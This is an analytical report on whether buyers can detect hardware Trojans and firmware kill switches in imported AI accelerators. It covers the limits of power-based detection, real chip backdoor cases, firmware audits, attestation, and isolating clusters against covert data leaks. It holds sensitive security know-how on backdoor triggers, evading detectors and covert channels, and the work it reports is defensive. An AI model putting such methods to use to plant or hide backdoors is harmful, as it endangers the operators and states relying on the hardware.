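Here T is the extra power the Trojan uses, V is the typical variation between clean chips, M is the noise in one measurement, and N is the number of measurements the inspector averages. k sets how cautious the inspector is about raising an alarm. If k is 3 and the variation follows a bell curve, about 13 clean chips in 10,000 will cause a false alarm. Half the time, the test will miss a Trojan whose signal only just reaches the limit.

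Averaging reduces the measurement noise, M, but not the variation between chips, V, because even two clean chips use different amounts of power.

Suppose an accelerator has 300 billion transistors and draws 600 watts, of which 120 watts is leakage. Each transistor then leaks about 0.4 billionths of a watt. A dormant Trojan of 1,000 gates, or roughly 4,000 transistors, would add 1.6 millionths of a watt. If clean chips typically differ by 1 percent in total power, V is 6 watts. With k at 3, the inspector needs a signal of at least 18 watts, which is about 11 million times the Trojan's.

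Changing the assumptions in this example hardly affects the conclusion. If the Trojan's gates were as active as the rest of the chip, they would still use only 8 millionths of a watt. If clean chips varied by 0.01 percent instead of 1 percent, the dormant Trojan would still be more than 100,000 times too small to detect. The sensitivity Agrawal and colleagues achieved would reveal a Trojan of 30 million transistors or more on this chip, but an attacker would have no reason to build one that large.

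A Trojan is easier to detect when inspectors measure a small part of the chip at a time. If a probe picked up only a thousandth of the chip's power, the variation would shrink to about a thousandth, and the Trojan's signal would be 11,000 times too weak to detect. If the inspector could then cancel 99 percent of the remaining variation, the signal would still be about 110 times too weak. Jain and colleagues describe work in which researchers divided a circuit into segments so that a Trojan would account for a larger share of its segment's power.

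Other research suggests that detection is at least as hard in practice as this calculation implies. *Quantification of Power Based Hardware Trojan Detection* used detailed circuit simulations and concluded that manufacturing variation can easily hide a Trojan's effect. In *Real-Time Trust Evaluation in Integrated Circuits*, Jin and Sullivan designed a Trojan that used power gating, a standard way to cut power to idle circuitry. The Trojan escaped advanced side-channel detection while dormant. In 2021 Jain and colleagues concluded that the field still lacked efficient and accurate ways to find analog Trojans or ones made only of logic gates, but they were more hopeful about Trojans that contain flip-flops.

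### When every chip has the Trojan

These tests all assume that the inspector has some clean chips to compare with. If the designer put the Trojan in the layout file, every chip has it and uses the same small amount of extra power, so the inspector will treat that power use as normal. Measuring more chips gives a more accurate average, but the average still includes the Trojan's extra power.

If a factory altered its masks partway through production, the inspector could compare the average of the earlier chips with that of the later ones. With 10,000 chips in each group and the figures above, random variation alone would make the averages differ by about 0.08 watts, which is still about 50,000 times the Trojan's signal. Batches also differ for reasons unrelated to tampering.

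The inspector could instead compare the chips with a simulation of the design, but only the vendor has the files needed to run one. If the design already contained a Trojan, the simulation would also include the Trojan's power use.

In *A Touch of Evil*, Mavroudis, Cvrcek and colleagues (2017) write that companies that build products from off-the-shelf chips can rely only on detection after manufacture, while companies that design their own chips can also take precautions beforehand. A state importing accelerators is in the same position as the companies that use off-the-shelf chips. Mavroudis and colleagues also argue that attackers have so far quickly found ways around new defenses.

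### Methods that need no clean chip

Some methods compare identical parts of the same chip. An accelerator has many copies of the same calculating block, so an inspector can run the same work on each copy and look for one that uses more power or runs slower. Differences between chips don't affect this comparison, though smaller differences between parts of one chip still do. The comparison can't reveal a Trojan that the designer put in every copy, or one in a part that has no copy, such as the circuitry that schedules work.

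Jain and colleagues describe a heat-map method that compares the warm areas of an idle chip with the active areas in its layout file. It doesn't require a clean chip, but it does require a clean layout file, so it doesn't help a buyer who suspects the designer.

The most promising method they describe uses an infrared laser to find flip-flops that don't belong to the scan chain. The laser shines through the back of the silicon, and the reflected light changes as the circuitry switches. Researchers can map everything on the chip that switches at a particular frequency by picking out changes in the light at that frequency.

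Researchers make two maps of the chip's flip-flops. For the first, the chip runs normally, and all its flip-flops show up because they receive the clock signal. For the second, the researchers put the chip in test mode and send alternating ones and zeros through the scan chain, so only the flip-flops in the chain show up. Any flip-flop that appears on the first map but not the second is suspicious. In an experiment on a Trust-Hub test circuit, this method separated the Trojan's flip-flops from the legitimate ones. The researchers didn't need a clean chip or any knowledge of what the circuit did.

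This works well against a dishonest factory, which has good reason to leave the Trojan's flip-flops out of the chain. But a dishonest designer could include them, because the designer decides what belongs in the chain and what counts as passing the test. Legitimate designs may also leave some flip-flops out, which would cause false alarms. The method can't find a Trojan that has no flip-flops, such as A2. The buyer also needs access to the test mode, which vendors usually lock before sale. Like other infrared methods, the laser has trouble with fine detail and with power wiring on the back of the chip.

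### The key in the ProASIC3

Researchers have found undocumented functions in several chips that were already on sale. In the three best-known cases, the functions seem to have been in the original designs and in every chip of the affected models, so comparing units would not have revealed them.

The ProASIC3 is an FPGA, a chip whose circuitry the customer configures after buying it. The American company Actel designed it in 2002 and launched it in 2005, according to eeNews Europe's *Microsemi tackles FPGA security worries*. Military and industrial customers used it in sensitive equipment. Actel, later part of Microsemi, told them nobody could read their configuration from the chip because it had no function for doing so.

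*Breakthrough silicon scanning discovers backdoor in military chip* (Skorobogatov and Woods, 2012) describes a search for hidden commands in an Actel chip. The researchers learned the normal commands for the chip's test port from files that Actel's design software produced. They then tried all the other command codes and checked how much data each one handled. Many codes that should have been unused did something.

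The researchers recorded the chip's power use to find out what these commands did. One command required a 128-bit key, which was so well concealed that they estimated extracting it with standard equipment would take about 2,000 years. They extracted it in about a day using a more sensitive technique of their own. The key unlocked several hidden functions, including the one for reading the configuration. The whole search took two weeks.

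Power measurement succeeded here because the researchers compared a chip with itself as they changed its input, so variation between chips didn't matter. They could also reduce measurement noise by averaging 4,096 recordings, as they did in one test, which cuts random noise by a factor of 64. They were also measuring a function while it was running, which is much easier than detecting a dormant one.

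Microsemi replied that it could neither confirm nor deny the findings without access to the researchers' equipment, according to SecurityWeek's *Chinese Chip Maker Comments on Backdoor Found on Chip*. The company said the chip had no feature designed to bypass the customer's security. It described the function as an internal test facility that was disabled in all shipped chips, and said nobody could enter it on a configured chip without the customer's passcode.

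The researchers replied that customers had to set a special fuse to get that protection, and that Microsemi hadn't told customers this. They added that they could extract the passcode too. Schneier on Security's *Backdoor Found (Maybe) in Chinese-Made Military Silicon Chips* (2012) quotes both replies. Errata Security (2012) accused both sides of dishonesty, but thought Microsemi was ignoring the main point, that the researchers had read the configuration after the company had assured customers this was impossible.

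Many news reports blamed China. The researchers had invited this by describing the chip in an early summary as made in China, with a backdoor "inserted by the manufacturer". In *Latest news on my Hardware Security Research*, Skorobogatov denies that the researchers ever accused China and says Microsemi later confirmed that the function was the factory test interface. A security researcher quoted in Schneier on Security thought it highly improbable that a factory could have added something so complex.

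Skorobogatov and Woods argue that the backdoor was deliberate, because Actel's design software refers to it and the chip carefully protects its key. This is good evidence that engineers built the function on purpose, but not that they meant anyone to use it against customers, since a company would also want to protect a factory test function. The researchers also had a commercial interest in a dramatic finding, because they were seeking money to develop their technique. Still, customers had been using the chip for seven years, relying on a false assurance.

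### The keys in Fudan's smart cards

A much simpler search uncovered a hidden key in smart cards from the Chinese chip company Shanghai Fudan Microelectronics. Its FM11RF08S chip, released around 2020, works with systems built for MIFARE Classic, a contactless card from the Dutch company NXP. Hotels use such cards as room keys. Teuwen (2024), in *MIFARE Classic*, tried every value of the card's one-byte command code. In a group of 16 codes where he expected only two to work, the card responded to all 16, and half required a key that he didn't have.

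Teuwen recovered that key in about two minutes by exploiting a weakness in how the card encrypts its messages. The same key worked on every FM11RF08S he could test. It gives access to data that the customer has blocked from being read. Quarkslab (2024), the security company where Teuwen works, says anyone who knows the key can recover all the customer's own keys after a few minutes with the card.

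Fudan's previous model, the FM11RF08, had a similar function with a different key. The company's website listed that model by November 2007, and Teuwen dated it to 2004 in a later talk, so the function had been on the market for nearly 17 years, and perhaps 20, before he published. Researchers had been studying MIFARE Classic cards for most of that time, so even a quick search of a familiar product can be worthwhile.

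The older key also worked on some cards that NXP's predecessor made between 1998 and 2001, and on cards from the German company Infineon. This makes it harder to believe that Fudan invented the function to spy on foreign customers. The companies might have shared a test function, or one might have copied another's design. Teuwen doesn't settle on an explanation, and nobody has shown what the function was for.

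### The registers in Apple's chips

Researchers at the Russian security company Kaspersky found the undocumented registers in Apple's chips while analyzing an attack on their colleagues' iPhones, not by testing the chips. Larin, Bezvershenko and Kucherin (2023) report that the attackers used the registers to bypass the hardware protection on the most sensitive part of the phone's memory. The attackers had already broken through several other defenses by then, so the registers alone would not have let them in.

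The researchers found no mention of the registers' addresses in Apple's firmware, its published source code or the files that list a device's hardware. An Apple M1 computer chip had the same feature, but the operating system never used the addresses while the researchers monitored them on a Mac. The registers' location suggested that they belonged to a small processor that manages the graphics circuitry.

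A fuzzer would have had little chance of discovering this feature, which worked only if software wrote to several registers in the right order and included a correct check code. In January 2024, after another researcher recognized the code as a standard type of error correction, Larin and colleagues concluded that the feature gave direct access to the chip's cache, a small, fast memory. They thought attackers might conceivably have worked this out by experiment, but only by solving many unknowns. They also thought someone might have revealed the information by mistake.

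The exploit covered five generations of iPhone chips, from the A12, which Apple released in 2018, to the A16, so customers had been using chips with the feature for about five years. The Record reports that the spying campaign had been active since 2019, but the attackers may not have used the registers from the beginning.

The Russian government blamed the United States for the campaign and alleged that it had targeted diplomats. Apple denied the allegations, and Kaspersky didn't attribute the attack to anyone. Kaspersky thought the feature may have been intended for testing or debugging, or left in by mistake. The attackers' intent is obvious, but we can't infer from it why Apple's engineers included the registers.

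Apple fixed the problem in July 2023 by having the operating system block access to those addresses. Microsemi could not do the same for the ProASIC3 because the chip's hidden function was accessible directly through the test port. Skorobogatov and Woods concluded that only a redesigned chip would remove it.

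## Auditing the firmware

Apple could block the undocumented registers with an update because software controls which parts of a chip anyone can use. The firmware in an AI accelerator has similar control over the chip, so a few extra lines of code could slow it down or stop it from starting. A kill switch in firmware would cost the vendor far less than one in the silicon, and the vendor could add it after the sale.

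Firmware is easier to check than circuitry. An auditor can copy a file exactly without damaging anything, and if 10,000 chips run the same file, one audit covers them all. But the auditor has to get a readable copy, confirm that the chips run it, and repeat the audit whenever the vendor releases a new version.

### What firmware a server contains

A modern GPU contains many small processors besides the ones that do its main calculations. According to RISC-V's (2025) summary of a talk by Nvidia vice president Frans Sijstermans, an Nvidia chip typically has 10 to 40 of these processors, so a server with eight GPUs would have 80 to 320. Nvidia builds them to RISC-V's open processor standard and has more than 30 control programs for them, for jobs such as managing power, memory and security.

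The programs share an operating system, startup code and libraries. An auditor has to review this shared code only once, but a backdoor in it could affect every program. The GPU system processor, or GSP, deserves the most attention because it has access to everything in the GPU. The driver sends it requests, and the GSP changes the GPU's settings to carry them out.

| Firmware or software | What it controls | What an auditor can usually read |
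|---|---|---|
| Boot code fixed in the GPU | Which firmware the GPU accepts | Nothing, without the vendor's help or physical inspection |
| GPU management processors | Nearly everything in the GPU | Files without source code, possibly encrypted |
| Baseboard-management controller | Power, remote access and updates for the server | The contents of its memory chip, and sometimes source code |
| Network card | Traffic to other machines | Update files without source code |
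| GPU driver | The work that reaches the GPU | Source code for the part in the operating system's core, but not for the rest |

The server's main processor, storage drives and power supplies have firmware too.

*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, an Nvidia white paper (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), warns that the effects can be catastrophic if the wrong person gains access to the baseboard-management controller. The paper says that Hopper and Blackwell, the two GPU generations before Rubin, deny the controller access to customers' data and show it little more than the card's health. The controller can still turn off the power, so an auditor looking for a kill switch has to examine the controller however well the GPU protects its data.

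### Signature checks at startup

An accelerator checks that the vendor has approved its firmware before running it. To approve a file, the vendor calculates its hash, a short number that changes if anyone alters the file, and signs the hash with a secret key. The chip checks the signature with the matching public key, which can't be used to make signatures.

The first check has to come from code that nobody can replace. On Hopper and Blackwell GPUs, according to Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*, a dedicated security processor starts from read-only memory inside the GPU before any other firmware may run. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, traced the sequence on Nvidia's H100, a Hopper GPU:

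1. The fixed boot code checks the security processor's firmware. Some servers have a separate controller outside the GPU that checks it as well.
2. The driver puts two files for the GSP in the server's memory, a small loader and the main program. It tells the security processor where to find the loader and supplies the loader's signature.
3. The security processor checks the loader and starts it.
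4. The loader checks the main program, and the GSP begins to run it.
5. The GSP starts another security processor, called SEC2. This happens inside the chip, where the researchers couldn't observe it.

The order of firmware checks differs between GPU generations, so an auditor has to trace it again for each one. The Linux kernel documentation's *Falcon (FAst Logic Controller)* says that on the older Ampere GPUs, the first check happens in SEC2. The code that passes this check "has access to pretty much everything on the chip" and then checks the GSP's main program.

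Nertney and Mandakolathur say that the GPU runs only firmware signed by Nvidia, and that the hardware prevents changes to it until the next reset. This protects the buyer from someone who intercepts a shipment or breaks into a server. But a buyer who found a kill switch couldn't simply delete it, because the corrected firmware would have no valid signature.

### Reading the code

Some firmware files are easy to get. Nvidia usually distributes the GSP's firmware with its driver, so anyone who downloads the driver has a copy. *Insecure Until Proven Updated* (2019) describes how researchers found the firmware for the security processor in AMD's server chips inside ordinary updates. They published a tool that lists the firmware's components and their loading order.

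Encryption can make a firmware file useless to an auditor. *One Glitch to Rule Them All* (2021) reports that AMD had encrypted two firmware components in a newer generation of server chips, and the researchers had to decrypt them before continuing. Nvidia's GPUs have checked firmware signatures since the Volta generation, and the Turing and Ampere generations added encryption and a way to revoke old versions.

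Vendors have legitimate reasons to encrypt firmware, since encryption makes it harder for competitors to copy the code and for attackers to find flaws in it. A buyer could ask for the decryption key instead of trying to break the encryption. The vendor would lose some secrecy but keep control of the firmware, because the decryption key doesn't let anyone sign new versions.

A decrypted file still contains only processor instructions as numbers. A disassembler turns these into readable instructions, and a decompiler turns them into something like source code, but without the original names and comments. Analysts then must work out what each function does. A kill switch needs a trigger, so they would start with functions that read the date, the chip's serial number or messages from outside. They would also work backward from every function that can cut the power, slow the clock or reject work,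 to find what can activate it.

Reading code can expose triggers that testing would almost never reach. For example, the code may compare an input with a 64-bit number that would take centuries to guess. But a careful vendor could leave a deliberate bug instead of an explicit trigger, just as a chip designer could.

Gu and colleagues show how much outsiders can learn without the firmware's source code. They monitored the driver, whose core Nvidia has published, and decoded 1,588 types of command passing between it and the GSP. This showed what the driver requested, but not how the GSP carried it out. They also tried to read about 4.2 million register locations on an H100 in confidential-computing mode, which protects a customer's data from whoever operates the server. The GPU hid nearly all of them, but 1,042 still returned a nonzero value. Nvidia has not published what each register does,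 and the researchers asked it to explain why these need to stay accessible.

AI models can now do much of the reading. They can suggest names for functions, explain disassembled code and identify changes between two versions. The total time saved depends on how much of the audit is reading. If reading takes 60 percent of the time and AI makes it ten times faster, the audit takes 46 percent as long as before. AI can also speed up some of the other work, but it can't compel a vendor to provide a decryption key.

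As with Trojan detectors, a dishonest vendor can test a backdoor against the same AI models that auditors use and revise it until the models no longer detect it. AI therefore helps most by catching carelessly hidden backdoors and by making it practical to check every update.

### Disabling code in mining machines and trains

The firmware in Bitmain's mining machines contained a remote shutdown, which became public in April 2017 under the name Antbleed. Every few minutes, each machine sent its serial number and network address to a server that Bitmain controlled. If the server replied with a particular message, the machine stopped mining. The machine didn't verify who had sent the reply, so anyone able to intercept its traffic could have shut it down too.

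Bitmain said it had never finished this anti-theft feature. The code had been in the company's published source for months before it attracted wide attention. Publishing source code only helps if somebody reads it carefully. Owners could block the feature by redirecting the server's address, because a machine that got no reply kept mining.

In 2022, several trains made by the Polish company Newag would not start after an independent workshop had serviced them. The workshop hired members of Dragon Sector, a group of security researchers. They had no source code, so they copied the software from the trains' control computers and disassembled it. They made their findings public in December 2023.

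The researchers found several conditions that could disable a train. The code contained the coordinates of workshops, including those of Newag's competitors, and disabled a train if its GPS position showed that it had stayed at one too long. Other conditions involved a replaced part or a particular date. Newag denied putting such code in the trains and sued the researchers. A list of competitors' workshops is very hard to explain as a programming mistake, whoever wrote it.

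The train case is good evidence that skilled people can find a kill switch without the vendor's help. But the researchers knew that something was stopping the trains, and they could compare trains that worked with trains that didn't. A state checking new accelerators would probably have only working ones to examine, and the firmware might be encrypted.

### Matching source code to the shipped file

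Auditors can work much faster if the vendor gives them the source code, but they must then confirm that the shipped firmware was built from it. To do this, they build the firmware themselves with the vendor's tools and settings and compare the result with the shipped file. If every bit matches, they can audit the source code with some confidence.

Harmless differences often prevent a match. The file may include the date of the build, or a slightly different version of a tool may arrange the same instructions in another order. A vendor can remove these differences so that anyone who repeats the build gets an identical file. Engineers call this a reproducible build.

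A perfect match between the shipped firmware and a copy built from its source code doesn't rule out a backdoor inserted by the compiler, the program that turns source code into instructions. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, explained in 1984 how a compiler could insert a backdoor that appears nowhere in the source code. An auditor who used the vendor's compiler would reproduce the backdoor, and the files would still match. Using a compiler from an independent source reduces this risk, but the resulting file will probably not match the vendor's bit for bit.

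### Britain's Huawei evaluation center

Britain has tried this kind of audit for longer than almost anyone. The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010 to examine Huawei's equipment for British telephone and internet networks. The Chinese company owned the centre, but the government's cybersecurity agency, the NCSC, oversaw its technical work. Its permanent staff needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services, and outside auditors checked each year that Huawei's headquarters wasn't interfering.

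At the end of 2018 the center had 38 staff, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* (2019). That year they completed 39 product evaluations, up from 27 in 2017, and three evaluations of larger systems. They reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to network operators. Some would have let an attacker crash equipment, and others were as basic as default passwords. Newer product versions still contained flaws that the center had reported in earlier ones.

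The NCSC blamed these defects on poor engineering and did not believe that the Chinese state had caused them. The poor engineering also made backdoors harder to rule out, because an auditor has little chance of picking out one deliberate flaw among hundreds of accidental ones. An attacker may also be able to exploit the accidental flaws without needing a backdoor.

The center had Huawei's source code but couldn't confirm that it matched the files running in British networks. It would accept files that were equivalent but not identical, as long as it could explain the differences. Huawei supplied four products for a trial. By the time of the 2018 annual report, the center could repeat the build of one, a broadband product. But no British operator could install that version, because it depended on other versions that the operators didn't have. The center had not finished validating the other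 three products by the end of the year.

The HCSEC Oversight Board attributed the problem to Huawei's build process. The computers that built the software contained leftovers from earlier builds. Some tools were out of date, and some could produce different results from the same source code. The center couldn't recreate many of the setups. The board questioned whether continuing the trial was worthwhile before Huawei rebuilt the process from scratch. It also noted that matching source code to a file doesn't show that the code is secure.

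Matters had improved somewhat by 2020. The center had 39 staff that year and produced 30 reports despite the pandemic, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021*. Huawei provided eight builds whose source code the NCSC could link to the product, and promised to do the same for every official release of its network products sold in Britain from December 2020. It also fixed all the vulnerabilities the center had reported. But the board found no overall improvement in product quality.

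It is hard to tell from public sources whether Huawei kept its promise. City AM's *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years* says the government stopped publishing the annual reports after 2021, although the center continued its work.

Politics also limited what the center could do. After the United States tightened its sanctions on Huawei in 2020, the NCSC worried that it could no longer provide enough assurance about some products and advised operators to stop buying them. The government decided that year to remove Huawei from Britain's 5G networks by 2027. An importing state could face the same problem if new export controls forced a chip vendor to change its parts or suppliers, or to stop cooperating with inspectors.

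The British example suggests that auditing accelerator firmware would be possible but slow. The center had a cooperative vendor, full source code and about 40 people, but took ten years to link the source code to eight builds. A chip vendor with better engineering could make this much quicker. But the NCSC aimed to evaluate each relevant product at least once every two years, and a vendor may release many firmware updates in that time.

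### Attestation and what it proves

Once auditors have approved a file, they have to confirm that the chip runs it. Nvidia's GPUs can produce an attestation, a signed report of the firmware they are running. Nvidia's *Trusted Computing Solutions Release Notes* list the H20 and H800, which were designed for China, among the GPUs that support confidential computing, so a Chinese buyer could use attestation too.

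Gu and colleagues describe how attestation works on an H100. Nvidia burns a unique secret key into each GPU during manufacture. At startup, the GPU combines this key with measurements of its firmware to create a second key, which it uses to sign an attestation report. The report contains 64 records, each with the hash of a piece of firmware or a setting. A program on the buyer's server, called a verifier, checks the signature and compares the hashes with an approved list downloaded from Nvidia.

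If the firmware hash in a GPU's signed report matches one that Nvidia has approved, that is strong evidence that no one other than Nvidia tampered with the firmware. An interceptor who changed the firmware would also change its hash, and couldn't sign a false report without the GPU's secret key. But Nvidia supplies the list of approved hashes, so a match shows only that Nvidia approved the firmware, which could still contain a kill switch that Nvidia put there.

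Rajwade, an engineer at Google, claims much more for attestation in *Silicon-Level Sovereignty* (2026), writing that infrastructure "is considered sovereign" when a report matches the known good state. The paper describes Nvidia's online verification service as a third-party audit. That may satisfy a company that trusts Nvidia and worries about its cloud provider, but it doesn't help a state that suspects Nvidia, because Nvidia itself would be doing the audit.

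A buyer that had audited the firmware could make its own list of approved hashes. A match would then mean that the chip reports running the audited file. That would be considerably better, but the chip's designer could have built it to report one file and run another. Reading the board's memory chips independently, or recording the files the driver loads, would show what firmware the GPU received but not what the GPU did with it.

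Acceptance tests have a similar limit. The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules for protecting AI laboratories from the most capable states. Under these rules, organizations should test a sample of accelerators before accepting a delivery. The tests should confirm that the server can't read protected memory, that attestation reports are valid, and that the chip rejects unsigned firmware.

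These tests are worth running because they could expose a badly configured or counterfeit chip. But a chip that rejects unsigned files may still accept malicious firmware with the vendor's signature. Testers also can't check whether the chip would accept firmware signed with a second, undisclosed key, because they don't have that key. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that someone who alters a chip during manufacture can bypass all its other security mechanisms.

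The fixed boot code determines which keys the chip accepts, so it might well contain a second key. Some chips let software read this code, but many lock it after startup, and a compromised chip could return a clean copy instead. An inspector who doesn't trust the chip has to read the code from the silicon. In some kinds of read-only memory, a microscope can distinguish ones from zeros by the connections in each cell. In others the difference is in the doping, which ordinary electron-microscope pictures don't show. The inspector would also have to trace the surrounding circuitry to confirm that the chip starts from that memory.

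The boot code is small, and because the vendor can't change it after manufacture, one successful inspection would remain valid for that chip. Baker and colleagues propose open-source designs for secure startup that rival states could examine together, but nobody has yet developed such designs to the required standard or built them into leading AI chips.

### The signing key and the next update

A firmware audit covers only the version that the auditors examined. Even if the audit proves that every chip runs harmless firmware, the vendor can later sign a new version that contains a kill switch, and the chips will accept it as genuine. A thief who stole the signing key could do the same, as could a government that forced the vendor to use it.

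Someone who holds the signing key can switch off a chip only if they can also get new firmware onto it. The buyer's staff normally install updates. The GPU loads the GSP's firmware from the buyer's own server each time it starts, so the buyer can choose which signed version to load. The danger is much greater if the server downloads updates automatically or an outsider can get into the baseboard-management controller.

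A careful buyer would hold back each update until auditors had examined it. They could compare it with the previous version and concentrate on the changes, which should take less time than the first audit. They could also compare its hash with those of the copies sent to customers in other countries. A mismatch might reveal a version made for one buyer, but a match would not rule out targeting, because the same file could behave differently on chips with certain serial numbers.

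These checks take time, and many updates fix security flaws. If an update arrives every three months and each audit takes two, the buyer spends two months out of every three without the latest fixes. Meanwhile, attackers can compare the old and new versions to find out what the vendor fixed.

The buyer could refuse all updates. This would keep out any kill switch the vendor added later, but any flaw found from then on would go unfixed. New AI software may also require a newer driver, which may come with new GSP firmware. An isolated data center can tolerate old flaws better than one connected to the internet, but it would still miss improvements in speed and reliability.

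A firmware update can be irreversible. Nvidia's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* warns that servers using Secure AI, its name for these confidential-computing features, can't go back to Hopper firmware 1.7.1 or earlier once they have version 1.8.0 or later. Vendors often prevent such rollbacks so that attackers can't reinstall a version with known flaws. But a buyer that found something suspicious after installing the update couldn't return to the version it had audited.

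Attestation can also make the buyer depend on the vendor's servers. In the check Gu and colleagues describe, the verifier queries an Nvidia service to see whether Nvidia has revoked any of the certificates used to authenticate the GPU. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that in confidential-computing mode, programs can run only after attestation succeeds. Nvidia could therefore make the check fail by revoking a certificate, without changing any firmware. The buyer could probably avoid this by modifying the verifier, which runs on the buyer's own server, or by leaving the mode off.

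Confidential computing isn't meant to guarantee that a GPU keeps running. Nvidia's white paper excludes denial-of-service attacks from the threats it covers, and a kill switch, like those attacks, makes a system unavailable.

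## Isolating chips that cannot be proved clean

A buyer who can't prove that its accelerators are clean can still limit what a backdoor in them could do by isolating them, which requires no design files and destroys no chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes watching a cluster's connections, partly because inspecting chips is difficult. It cites an April 2026 survey's conclusion that no single check on a chip's design or manufacture gives enough assurance against a highly capable attacker.

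### Controlling what leaves

Stolen data needs a channel out, so the safest option is to have no outside connection and carry data in and out on drives. This suits a cluster that trains models, because it may have only one finished model to export after months of work. A cluster that answers customers over the internet needs a connection, but its owner can send all traffic through a gateway, which forwards only expected kinds of message to approved addresses and records what passes. The buyer should build the gateway from parts that the suspected vendor didn't supply. The separate network that administrators use to reach the baseboard-management controllers needs the same protection.

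A gateway would also catch connections that nobody meant to hide. For example, Nvidia's documentation, updated in November 2026, lists as a known issue that one of its Windows graphics drivers contacts an Nvidia download server. This may not be malicious, but the gateway would block and record the attempt.

Recording all traffic is practical only at the edge of a cluster. *DualPath* (2026) describes a standard Nvidia cluster in which each GPU has its own network card for traffic to GPUs in other servers. Each card can carry 400 gigabits, or 50 gigabytes (GB), per second, so the cards of 100,000 GPUs could carry 5 million GB per second. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a cluster of that size, serving a language model to customers at full capacity, would send about 40 GB per second to the outside world, which is less than a single GPU's card can carry.

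Hard drives cost about €500 for 28 terabytes in early 2026, according to Cankaya and colleagues. At that price, recording the internal traffic at full speed would cost about €90,000 per second. Recording a year of traffic at the edge would cost about €22.5 million, which they estimate is less than 1 percent of the cost of such a data center. Their estimate for the edge is deliberately high, because it assumes that each token (a word or word fragment) leaves the data center in about 200 bytes of packaging.

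*DualPath* describes a cluster in which the network between GPUs is separate from the storage network and so needs no outside connection. Baker and colleagues would also like to copy some of the internal traffic for analysis. They think that engineers could add the necessary devices to existing chips, but that the strongest versions would require new hardware beside the chip.

A buyer can also limit how fast data leaves the chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests giving a group of, say, 128 chips fast links to one another but only enough outside bandwidth for the text that users see. The limit is meant to stop separate groups from training a large model together, but it would also slow a thief. If each chip produced 2,000 tokens a second and each token took 18 bits, the group would need about 4.6 megabits per second. Copying out a one-terabyte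 model at that speed would take about 20 days and leave no bandwidth for users' answers.

### A gateway for two sides that distrust each other

Cankaya and colleagues designed their gateway for a slightly different situation. Two states have agreed to limit AI, and an inspector wants evidence that a data center isn't secretly doing forbidden work. The operator doesn't want the inspector to read its data, and neither side trusts a processor that the other controls. Outgoing traffic would go through these steps:

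1. A processor called an active warden overwrites the parts of each packet's header that could hide a message, such as freely chosen port numbers. It uses random numbers to which both sides contribute. Each side commits to a number before either reveals one, so neither can steer the result.
2. The warden holds the packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, because the gaps between packets could also carry a message.
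3. Another processor calculates hashes of the packets' contents and sends only the hashes to the inspector.
4. Optical splitters, which divide a beam of light without any electronics, let each side check what the other's processors send. The operator can confirm that the inspector receives nothing but hashes.

The inspector can later pick hashes at random and ask the operator to reproduce the data behind them in a secure facility. If 0.1 percent of the records were false, 3,200 such checks would have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one.

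The design assumes that the gateway is the only way for data to leave the building, so someone has to guard and search the building. It also assumes that the operator stores all the data behind the hashes, and that someone can rerun the computations closely enough to recognize a doctored output.

Nobody has built the device. Cankaya and colleagues have only simulated it in software, and the simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, roughly 1/8,000 of what their 100,000-GPU example needs. But others have built active wardens that handle 100 gigabits per second, and Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team could build a demonstration device in only a few months.

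An importing state has an easier problem because it owns the data center and suspects only the equipment inside. It can read its own traffic, so it doesn't need the hashes or the shared random numbers. The two-sided version would be useful if the exporting country insisted on monitoring how the buyer used the chips.

### What can still get out

A malicious chip can also hide data in legitimate output. A language model usually chooses each token partly at random, and the chip could steer those choices to spell out a message to a customer who knows the code. Rerunning the computation exposes most of this steering, but some can go undetected because tiny rounding differences can also change the output of a clean chip. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that about 0.1 bits per token could still leak. For 200,000 GPUs at full capacity, that comes to about 40 megabits per second, far more than any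 other leak they expect to remain. This is a worst case, because it assumes the attacker controls and collects every output.

Software that removes the rounding differences would shrink this leak. But if the buyer suspects the chips, the rerun can't safely use another chip of the same model, which might contain the same Trojan and produce the same doctored output. It would have to use other processors and imitate the accelerator's rounding exactly. Researchers have simulated individual calculating units this way, but someone would still have to extend the work to a complete system.

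Computers can also leak data through power lines, heat and radio, none of which pass through the gateway. Mordechai Guri and colleagues at Ben-Gurion University in Israel have measured such leaks from ordinary computers running malicious software. They sent about 1,000 bits per second through power lines and by radio over about two meters, but at most 8 bits per hour by heat between neighboring machines. Shielding, power filters and a wide guarded area around the building make these signals harder to receive.

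| Route out | Rate | Time to leak a 1-terabyte model | Time to leak a 256-bit key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted connection at the edge | 40 GB per second | 25 seconds | Almost none |
| Steered choice of tokens | 40 megabits per second | 2.3 days | Almost none |
| Power line or radio | 1,000 bits per second | About 250 years | 0.3 seconds |
| Timing of faked hardware failures | About 1,000 bits per day | About 22 million years | 6 hours |
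| Heat | 8 bits per hour | About 114 million years | 32 hours |

Isolation can therefore make stealing a whole model very slow, but it can't reliably protect a short secret such as an encryption key. Buyers should keep long-lived keys off the accelerators. Mavroudis and colleagues used more than a hundred off-the-shelf security chips to build a device for handling keys, and split each key so that no single chip held all of it. Protecting a large model this way would be far harder, because an accelerator has to read the weights to use them.

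### Why a kill switch is harder to stop

Isolation reliably blocks a shutdown command that the vendor sends directly over the internet, but the trigger can also arrive in ordinary data. Trippel, Shin and colleagues write in *Bomberman* that Trojans with data triggers can't target isolated machines, because the attacker has to interact with the machine after delivery. That seems too strong for an AI cluster. Even if staff carry everything in on drives, the training data, model files and software come from outside, and any of these could contain the trigger.

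A cluster that serves customers also receives whatever they type. Cankaya and colleagues don't try to limit hidden messages entering the data center, so their gateway would let a trigger through. They suggest a later version could reword incoming requests without changing their meaning.

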